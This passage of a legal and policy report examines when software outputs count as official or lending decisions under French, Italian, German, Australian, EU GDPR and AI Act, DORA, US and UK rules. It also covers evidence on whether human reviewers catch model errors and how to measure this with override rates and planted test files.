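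In December 2019 the court added two principles. A person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it, and the authority must prevent discrimination, for instance by correcting inaccurate data. Unlike the German legislature, the court saw no reason in principle to bar algorithms from discretionary decisions. It also gave little weight to trade secrets, holding that a company whose software is used to exercise public power must accept the transparency this requires.

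Both courts' tests concern the authority's control over the system as a whole, and neither court looked for a mental process behind each decision. This approach seems more useful when an office handles thousands of similar claims. It also makes the choice of supplier matter.

### Mastering a model that belongs to someone else

Conventional benefits software can pass the French test fairly easily, because a developer can print out its rules and an official can follow them for any claimant. An authority that uses a foundation model cannot do this, because the provider controls the training and updates and keeps much of its work secret.

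Updates are the easiest of these problems to manage. The Conseil's ban covers algorithms that revise their own rules, which a foundation model doesn't ordinarily do, because its settings stay fixed until the provider releases a new version. But an authority that lets the provider change the system without its approval has not mastered the changes either, so the Conseil's reasoning must surely extend to those updates. Like the health insurer, the city could test each new version on old claims before switching.

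Such a test can miss rare errors. Suppose a new version misreads a kind of payslip that appears in one claim in 2,000. If the city tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen claims, the chance that none of them contains such a payslip is (1999/2000)^1000, or about 61%. In a year with 40,000 claims, the error would affect about 20 people. The city would do better to choose its test claims deliberately and include examples of every unusual document its staff remember.

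Mastery also means changing the system when the law changes. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, cite a 2025 Australian case in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support after failing to update the automated system to reflect a change in the law.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The Italian answer of requiring suppliers to accept transparency works if the supplier has rules it would prefer to hide. But an AI provider could publish everything it has and still be unable to say which rule led to a particular refusal, because the model consists of billions of numbers, not written criteria. The model can give reasons for its answer, but those may not be the reasons that produced it, so a city that forwarded them to the resident would not be explaining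 how it had applied the algorithm.

The most promising solution is to have the model extract the facts and an ordinary program apply written rules to them. For example, the model extracts a monthly income of 1,650 euros from a payslip, and the program compares it with a ceiling of 1,600. The city can then tell the resident which figure it used, which document it came from, and what the ceiling is, so a resident who earned 1,560 will spot the mistake. A strict judge might object that the model is still part of the processing and that nobody can explain how it read the payslip. That objection seems weak for a number that anyone can check against the document, but much stronger if the model has to extract "vulnerability" from a social worker's notes.

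### Where reform stands

Australia has recently moved furthest towards letting software exercise judgement. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that a bill introduced in 2026 would allow the head of the scheme's agency to use computer programs where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, this was unprecedented in Australian law. The bill goes well beyond the objective criteria that drafters consider straightforward to automate, and it would bypass the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* entirely.

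The government described the power more modestly, referring to administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). In July it agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's summary of the last round of amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no further change on automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). Under the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the schedule on automation took effect a week later.

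Brennan and colleagues wanted a general ban on automating discretion, except where exercising it clearly benefits the person. They also objected that the minister could add provisions to the automated list without a new Act. Their concerns are based on the assessment tool for aged care, which sets a person's level of funding from data that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override it, and a Senate inquiry heard that 834 people had asked for a review, iTnews reports. The Senate has voted for a bill that would let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by July.

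Australia still has no general law on automated official decisions, although the royal commission on Robodebt recommended one in 2023. Robodebt was an unlawful scheme that automatically raised debts against benefit recipients. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework. On 7 September an independent MP introduced a rival bill, which Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents as a safeguard against another Robodebt. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require that people be able to override high-risk systems.

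Canada relies mainly on an internal government rule. Since 2020 the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to score each system's likely impact on a four-level scale and publish the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The legal power to automate must come from a statute, not the directive. Canada's immigration Act, for instance, lets officers make decisions using an automated system that the minister provides. Applicants have found it hard to challenge a department's claim that an official made the decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who was denied a work permit blamed software that the visa office used to process applications, but the Federal Court found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision.

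The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection rule on solely automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene on request. Tighter limits apply to health and other sensitive data. The Act doesn't cover whether a software output counts as a public body's decision, so a council that meets all these conditions may still lack the power to let software decide.

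For some benefits, Parliament settled that point in the Social Security Act 1998. Section 2 allows a decision that belongs to the Secretary of State to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section does not cover decisions that belong to a council. It also raises the same doubt as the Australian phrase about control, because no civil servant operates an AI provider's servers. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, added automated decisions in the public sector to its programme of work in 2025.

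### Three claims at the benefits office

Suppose three residents apply to the city in the running example, where applicants must earn less than 1,600 euros a month to qualify. The first earns 1,450 euros. The second also earns less than the limit but shares a flat, so the office must determine whether the two tenants live as a couple, in which case both incomes count. The third earns 1,650 euros and asks for a hardship payment, which the office may grant but doesn't have to.

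Software could decide the first claim almost everywhere, provided a statute allows it. A German office could let software decide under the social code unless something in the file required an official. A French office would have to disclose the algorithm, and an Italian office would need someone able to reject the result. If the resident had attached a medical certificate and the software processed it, the French office could not leave the decision to software alone.

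The second claim depends on whether the tenants are a couple. That question has a right answer in principle, but the evidence may be a shared bank account and a neighbour's statement. In Germany a court would probably decide the question for itself, so the ban on automating decisions that involve a margin of judgement might not apply. The office would still have good reason to send a file with conflicting evidence to an official. In France the office would have trouble explaining how a model weighed the neighbour's statement against the bank records, unless it had written down beforehand what counts.

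Section 35a would rule out fully automating the hardship payment decision. The special rule for social benefits would be a poor basis for full automation, because the applicant is asking the office to consider an unusual personal situation. A law like the new Australian one could authorise full automation. Italian judges would allow a model to help if an official could depart from its result.

Automating only approvals, which recipients are unlikely to contest, would not remove the need for a statute that makes the software's output the office's own decision. Without one, a resident who has already spent the payment on rent could receive a demand to return it. Pintarich's letter was also an approval. Brennan and colleagues would accept automated approvals even for discretionary decisions, where the benefit is clear.

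## When does relying on a model's output amount to handing over the decision?

Having a loan officer or public official sign off on a model's output can avoid many doubts about automated decisions, but it may not be enough if that person follows the model almost every time. Under EU data protection law, the output may then be the legally relevant decision, and the company that produced it may have to answer for it. The leading case concerns a German credit agency whose statistical model was much simpler than a foundation model.

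### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their finances, health or reliability. The article has three exceptions:

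- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the controller relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A fully automated decision may rest on sensitive data, including health data, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health insurer therefore could not rely on its contract with a patient to let software alone refuse a physiotherapy claim.

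### The credit agency that "only" sent a score

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only informed its business partners, who made the decisions.

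The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) checked three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and includes "a measure" that affects someone. The judges held that the term was broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
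2. **It rests solely on automated processing.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The judges looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at what a bank employee did with it afterwards.
3. **It affects the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score was itself a decision because the lenders drew strongly on it. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank, which did owe one, generally would not have the information to give it. Companies could then escape Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

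The judges described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. It had no loan contract with OQ, so in practice it would need her explicit consent or a suitable law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was suitable, because it regulated the use of a score but not its calculation. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the first in which the Court interpreted Article 22.

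### What is left of "we only supply a score"

After this judgment, a supplier cannot tell from its own product whether it is making decisions. The same score is a decision if one lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, but may be only information if another weighs it against a long conversation with the applicant. Suppliers can fairly object that this makes them answer for conduct they do not control, though they can ask customers how they use the score, limit that use by contract and refuse customers who ignore the limits. The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, except to mention "almost all cases".

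SCHUFA was a controller that calculated scores from its own records. The vendor in the running example usually processes applicants' data on the bank's instructions, which makes the vendor a processor and the bank the controller, so the ruling then mainly affects the bank. If its officers refuse nearly everyone the software marks as risky, the bank has probably made an automated decision each time, even though an officer clicked to confirm it. The company that trained the foundation model is further removed from the decision and may not know that its model is assessing borrowers.

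Under the judgment, not every automated step is a decision. A model that copies monthly pay from a payslip is not evaluating the applicant, although the formula that uses the figure may be. If a model writes "recommend refusal, unstable income", it has evaluated the applicant and left the officer less to do than a score alone would.

Real human involvement can take a decision out of Article 22. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require oversight that is more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge or qualifications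 the reviewers had. An institution that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the review was real.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

The second important ruling arose from a phone contract for €10 a month. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, but the company would not explain it adequately.

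The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) held in February, in case C-203/22, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over a complicated formula does not meet that standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

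A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must submit the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

An institution can follow the judges' suggestion even if it uses a foundation model that nobody can fully explain. If a bank's software recommends refusing an applicant with a monthly income of €2,100 and a nine-month gap in employment, the bank can rerun the file with an income of €2,400, then with no gap, and tell the applicant which change reversed the recommendation. It should repeat each run several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. Passing on the model's own stated reasons, which the city could not rely on either, might not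 meet the duty to explain the procedure "actually applied", as datenschutz-notizen quotes the judgment.

### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, in November 2025, but Article 22 of the GDPR had not changed by early December 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This second change would help banks considerably, because under a strict reading of "necessary" a lender would struggle to show that no employee could have read the application.

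National governments resisted the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also kept the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. However, its explanatory text would still allow a company to automate a decision even if a person could make it.

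The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February, after which the two sides can negotiate with the Commission. Parliament's draft report would strengthen the safeguards on automated decisions, according to the Austrian business chamber's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (WKO, 2026). Any line could still change, as *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out.

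### What the AI Act adds

The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act covers the insurance uses mentioned earlier, systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness (except those used to detect financial fraud), and systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The bank's and the city's software may therefore be high-risk, as may any software the insurer uses to set premiums.

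Article 14 requires the company that supplies the finished system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. For the bank, that company is normally the software vendor, not the developer of the underlying model. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

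The institution has its own duties under Articles 26 and 27. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For the credit and insurance uses above, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

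These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a separate omnibus on AI has postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, the omnibus was published on 24 July, and the duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses on the Act's list, which include credit and insurance. For AI built into regulated products, they will start on 2 August 2028.

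Even after 2027, the AI Act will not require a person to decide each loan. It requires human oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, so a bank could satisfy Article 14 by monitoring the software and intervening when something goes wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR will still govern whether the software may refuse an applicant without a human decision. Neither law sets a measure of whether the overseer notices mistakes, which is a weakness in both.

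### Do reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to supervise algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. Green also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame to front-line staff. The evidence came largely from older tools such as risk scores. Green wanted agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that their proposed oversight works.

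The study closest to the bank's situation is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow one as the other, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

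An experiment with invented applicants cannot reproduce the pressure of a real job, where an officer might care more about mistakes or have less time to find them. The comparison between the two groups is still informative because, however much effort participants made, they did not follow the AI any less when it discriminated. Correcting the AI helped applicants more than adding a reviewer did.

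Language models present fluent reasons with their answers, which gives reviewers something more to rely on. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The sample is small, but the result bears directly on the AI Act's reliance on training, because the errors misled physicians who had more training than most loan officers will get.

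In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles across three experiments and let them consult an AI assistant, secretly controlling whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance, but accuracy still depended on whether the AI was right. Puzzles are a poor substitute for loan files, although they do have a single right answer.

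Some ways of arranging the work make review worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Loan software often makes disagreeing more work too, for example by letting an officer accept a refusal with one click but requiring a written justification to reverse it. In the study, people who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

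The format of the answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. A highlighted line in the payslip would therefore help the bank's officer more than three paragraphs on why the applicant is a risk.

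Models have improved since most of these tests, but that does not make review easier. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row is in much the same position. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer is most useful for information unavailable to the model, such as a call from the applicant's employer.

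### How an institution can tell real review from a signature

Software logs can supply three measures of human review: the time a reviewer spends on a file compared with the time it takes to read it, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse (the override rate), and the share of planted errors they catch. To obtain the third, the institution adds files whose correct outcome it already knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and removes them before any letter goes out. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

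Institutions like to cite a low override rate because it seems to show that the model is good. Suppose two banks use the same kind of software, which recommends 5,000 refusals a month at each bank, and reviewers at each reverse 50 of them, or 1%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refusals that are wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers reverse | 45 | 50 |
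| Sound refusals that reviewers reverse by mistake | 5 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals that reach applicants | 5 | 450 |

The override rate, the share of a model's recommendations that reviewers reverse, does not show on its own how well they check its output. A bank with an accurate model and attentive reviewers can have the same rate as a bank with a poor model and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that they reverse by mistake, the override rate is *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. A bank that knows only this total cannot work out *e* or *c*. A high override rate could mean a bad model or reviewers who reverse sound recommendations on a hunch.

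A bank can estimate *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that its reviewers catch, by planting errors. Each bank inserts 100 files with a wrong refusal, and reviewers catch 90 at Bank A and 10 at Bank B. A senior colleague then rechecks the 50 real files at each bank where reviewers reversed the model, and finds that 45 reversals were justified at Bank A and all 50 at Bank B. Bank A can estimate that its model made 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 wrong recommendations, and Bank B that its model made 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500. With only 100 planted files, the figure for Bank B is rough and could be between about 290 and 900. Even at 290, with 50 caught, about 240 people a month wrongly lose a loan.

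Bank B can spot a problem earlier and with less work by checking its time logs. Suppose it has four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files for 20 days a month. Together they have 480 hours, or about 5 minutes 45 seconds per file, which is just enough to read six pages. If the logs show an average of 40 seconds, the reviewers used only 56 of those hours and cannot have read the files. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim was a more extreme case. Long times are weaker evidence of how files were reviewed, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. It is better evidence if reviewers spend longer on complicated files than on simple ones.

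These figures could also matter in court. A bank with an excellent model will almost always follow it, so it appears to resemble the lenders in the SCHUFA case. If the bank can show that its officers read the files and catch 90% of planted errors, it has a good argument that they make the decisions themselves and merely agree with the model most of the time. Bank B could hardly make that argument, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

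Planted errors work only if they resemble real ones. If the bank plants misplaced decimal points but its model's real mistakes are subtle misreadings of self-employed income, reviewers will catch more errors in the test than in their daily work, and the bank will underestimate the harm. Recommendations that staff reversed are a good source of test files, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. To find errors that everybody misses, the bank can have reviewers decide a random sample of files before they see the model's recommendation, then investigate every disagreement. At ten minutes a file, 100 files a month would take about 17 hours.

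## Which outsourcing rules apply when the service is a foundation model?

A bank can run tests by planting errors in its own files, but to interpret the results it must know whether the vendor has changed the model since the last test. It can insist on that information only if its contract gives it the right to, and the rules that cover the purchase determine which terms the contract must contain. A single purchase can come under two sets of rules. In the United States, guidance that covers the rest of a purchase may also not cover the part that uses a foundation model.

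### What counts as an ICT service

Most of what EU banks and insurers buy from AI companies comes under DORA, which has applied since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, meaning digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. According to the preamble, this definition should be read broadly, and it excludes only traditional analogue telephone services. Access to a foundation model over the internet clearly fits, as does loan software that runs on one. Unlike the old outsourcing guidelines, DORA applies whether or not the bank would otherwise have done the work itself.

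If a bank downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer is probably not a supplier under DORA, because it provides the bank with no service on an "ongoing basis". The bank must still manage the model as part of its own systems, and any company it pays to host or maintain the model does provide an ICT service.

The strictest duties apply to services that support a critical or important function. Under DORA, a function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the firm's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with other financial services law. The word "defective" matters for AI because a model that is always available but misreads incomes could put a bank in breach of its lending rules.

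Which outsourcing rules apply depends on the function the model supports. The same assistant can support a critical function in the lending department and an unimportant one in the office that writes the staff newsletter. The lending department's contract must set precise performance targets and require the supplier to report developments that could stop it from meeting them. It must also include audit and exit clauses, which are hard to obtain from AI companies.

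### The 2025 rules on subcontractors

Delegated Regulation 2025/532, in force since July 2025, governs the companies behind a bank's direct supplier, such as the AI provider, when the service supports a critical or important function. It works through the bank's contract with that supplier:

1. Before signing, the bank decides whether the supplier may subcontract at all. It has to consider whether the supplier can identify and monitor its subcontractors, whether the bank's own staff can oversee the arrangement, and what would happen if a subcontractor failed.
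2. The contract specifies which services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The supplier remains responsible to the bank for the subcontractors' work.
3. The supplier gives the bank advance notice of any material change to the subcontracting. It may go ahead only if the bank approves or lets the notice period pass without objecting.
4. The bank may terminate the contract if the supplier ignores an objection, acts before the notice period ends or subcontracts something the contract does not allow.

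If the vendor wanted to switch AI providers, the bank could use the notice period to run old applications through the new model. But a vendor with 200 customers is unlikely to keep the old model for one of them, so a small bank that objects may have to choose between the new model and a new vendor.

The European supervisory authorities drafted a further article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected it because it went beyond the mandate in DORA. Banks therefore avoided a duty that many could not have performed, though DORA still requires them to manage the risks that suppliers create.

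### When the service is mostly people

The EBA's guidelines of September 2026, EBA/GL/2026/09, cover bought services other than ICT services. The boundary is hard to apply because nearly every service now involves software. The 2025 draft dealt with mixed services in a footnote. According to PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, the bank itself would decide which rules applied by asking whether the ICT element was material to the service.

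Suppose a bank pays a company to decide claims from customers who have lost money to card fraud. The company's 60 employees each settle 20 claims a day, or 1,200 in total, and a language model drafts their letters. Without the model they might settle 16 each, which is still 80% of the total. People perform this service, so the EBA's guidelines apply. Two years later the company has six employees, and the model settles all but the hardest claims. If the model failed, the six employees could settle about 96 claims a day, or 8% of the total. The model has become material to the service, so DORA should apply, although the contract and the monthly invoice may look the same as before.

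Whether the service is classified as ICT or non-ICT has little effect on what the bank records. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the final guidelines, a bank's register should include ICT subcontractors that effectively underpin a non-ICT service if that service supports a critical or important function. The AI provider therefore belongs in the register either way. The classification matters more for the contract, because DORA and the subcontracting rules bind the bank directly, whereas a bank must only make every effort to comply with guidelines. A bank that expects its supplier to automate would do well to ask for DORA's terms from the start.

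Regulated financial services are the exception because, according to Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks*, they are by definition not ICT services under DORA. If a bank has another licensed firm process its payments, the service stays outside the ICT rules even if it runs largely on software. The licensed firm has its own duties under DORA, so it, rather than the bank, must deal with the AI provider.

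In a second article, PayTechLaw called the draft's separation of ICT from non-ICT services practically unmanageable and complained that the EBA's own list of non-ICT services consisted almost entirely of hybrids. DLA Piper (2026) noted that other respondents asked for a clearer definition. In its *response to EBA CP on the sound management of third party risk* (2025), the Irish banking federation (BPFI) wanted closer alignment with DORA. The final text does not seem to have settled the matter, since Morrison Foerster still expects firms to assess whether the ICT element is large enough to bring a service under DORA.

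The EBA's guidelines do not cover insurers. The health insurer in the running example would apply Solvency II's outsourcing rules to its claims administrator, and DORA as well if the administrator's software counts as an ICT service.

### BaFin's language-model assistant

In December 2025 BaFin published non-binding guidance on the ICT risks of AI. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, its main message is that AI systems have no separate regime and belong in the framework a firm already has under DORA. The management body would approve an AI strategy, and the firm would test AI systems as it tests other software, in proportion to how critical they are. BaFin recognises that language models are harder to test because they are complex and third-party providers update them often.

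The guidance includes a case study of a large language model assistant that a firm runs on different kinds of infrastructure. Where the model runs affects what the firm controls and what it must do. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, it can keep a version until it has tested the next one, but it is responsible for securing the system. If it uses a model through its own cloud account, it can usually choose among the versions on offer, and the cloud company becomes a supplier under DORA. If it buys a finished assistant, the vendor may choose the version, and the firm must obtain by contract what it could otherwise do itself.

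BaFin also addresses tools that employees build outside the IT department. If a loan officer asks an AI assistant to write a small program for sorting applications, the bank must document and test that program. BaFin warns that code written with AI may contain hidden dependencies or vulnerabilities. The law firm expects supervisors to treat the guidance as a benchmark even though it is not binding.

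### The American gap

American bank supervisors have long had separate guidance on model risk, the risk that relying on a model leads a bank to lose money or make bad decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with the two other federal banking agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

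The exclusion applies to some parts of the bank's loan software and not others. Suppose a foundation model reads the payslips, a statistical scorecard estimates the risk of default, and the foundation model then writes a recommendation. The guidance covers only the scorecard. But it treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, so a bank that validated the scorecard properly would have to check the incomes the foundation model extracted. Nothing in the guidance requires a similar check of the written recommendation, which is the part a loan officer is most likely to follow.

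The exclusion also has limited effect because SR 26-2 requires little even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models.

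Several other rules still apply to generative AI. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance leaves out. The 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers suppliers whatever technology they sell, although the Federal Reserve is working to simplify it. Lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused, and supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices, including those caused by poor management of model risk.

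Banks objected to the 2011 guidance because they thought its validation methods were unsuitable for systems that may answer the same question differently each time. In a July letter on the FSB's draft practices, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) argued that strict rules for banks alone would push activity towards less regulated competitors. For foundation models, they preferred outcome reviews and continuous monitoring to full transparency into a model's workings. That preference is sensible, and SR 26-2 already recommends outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring for vendors' models whose code and data the bank cannot see. Its methods would therefore suit foundation models reasonably well, which weakens the case for excluding them from the guidance.

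Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use tools they already have. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise describes the footnote as a challenge to adapt rather than a reprieve. Both arguments depend on examiners being willing to object. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies probably matter more than the footnote, since even guidance that covered every chatbot would achieve little if examiners could not criticise a bank for ignoring it.

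In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development. The group had 26 members according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), while ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) counted 23 states. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted the attorneys general's letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. A law on AI development could bind the AI provider, which SR 26-2 would not do even without the footnote, but it would not replace the guidance because it would not tell a bank how to test its loan software.

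In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

### Two British statements with different reach

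The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has separate statements on outsourcing and model risk. The model risk statement, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the American one but allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model that reads a file and writes a recommendation can qualify. The PRA expects banks to validate vendors' models to the same standard as their own and to monitor how they perform in the bank's own use.

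| Part of the loan software | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model reads the payslips | Excluded | Probably a model |
| Scorecard estimates the risk of default | Model | Model |
| Fixed rule refuses anyone above 8% | Not a model | Usually not a model, but the bank should consider similar controls if the rules are complex and important |
| Foundation model writes the recommendation | Excluded | Probably a model |

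SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so it excludes insurers and many smaller banks.

SS2/21, on outsourcing and third-party risk, has applied to banks and insurers since March 2022. It gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models as an example of a purchase that might not count as outsourcing, but the PRA still expects firms to control such purchases according to their importance. A mid-sized British bank without its own capital models would therefore manage its loan software mainly under SS2/21. The arrangement is outsourcing if the vendor assesses applications that the bank would otherwise assess itself, and the bank must notify the PRA before entering into any material outsourcing arrangement.

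### When the bank has no contract with the AI provider

DORA requires a firm to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and make it available to its supervisor. For a service that supports a critical or important function, the register must also show the subcontractors that effectively underpin it, meaning those whose failure would impair the service's security or continuity. In the running example, the loan software vendor would have rank 1, the cloud company rank 2 and the AI provider rank 3. The bank records each company's identification code, the type of service, the function it supports and where the supplier stores and processes data.

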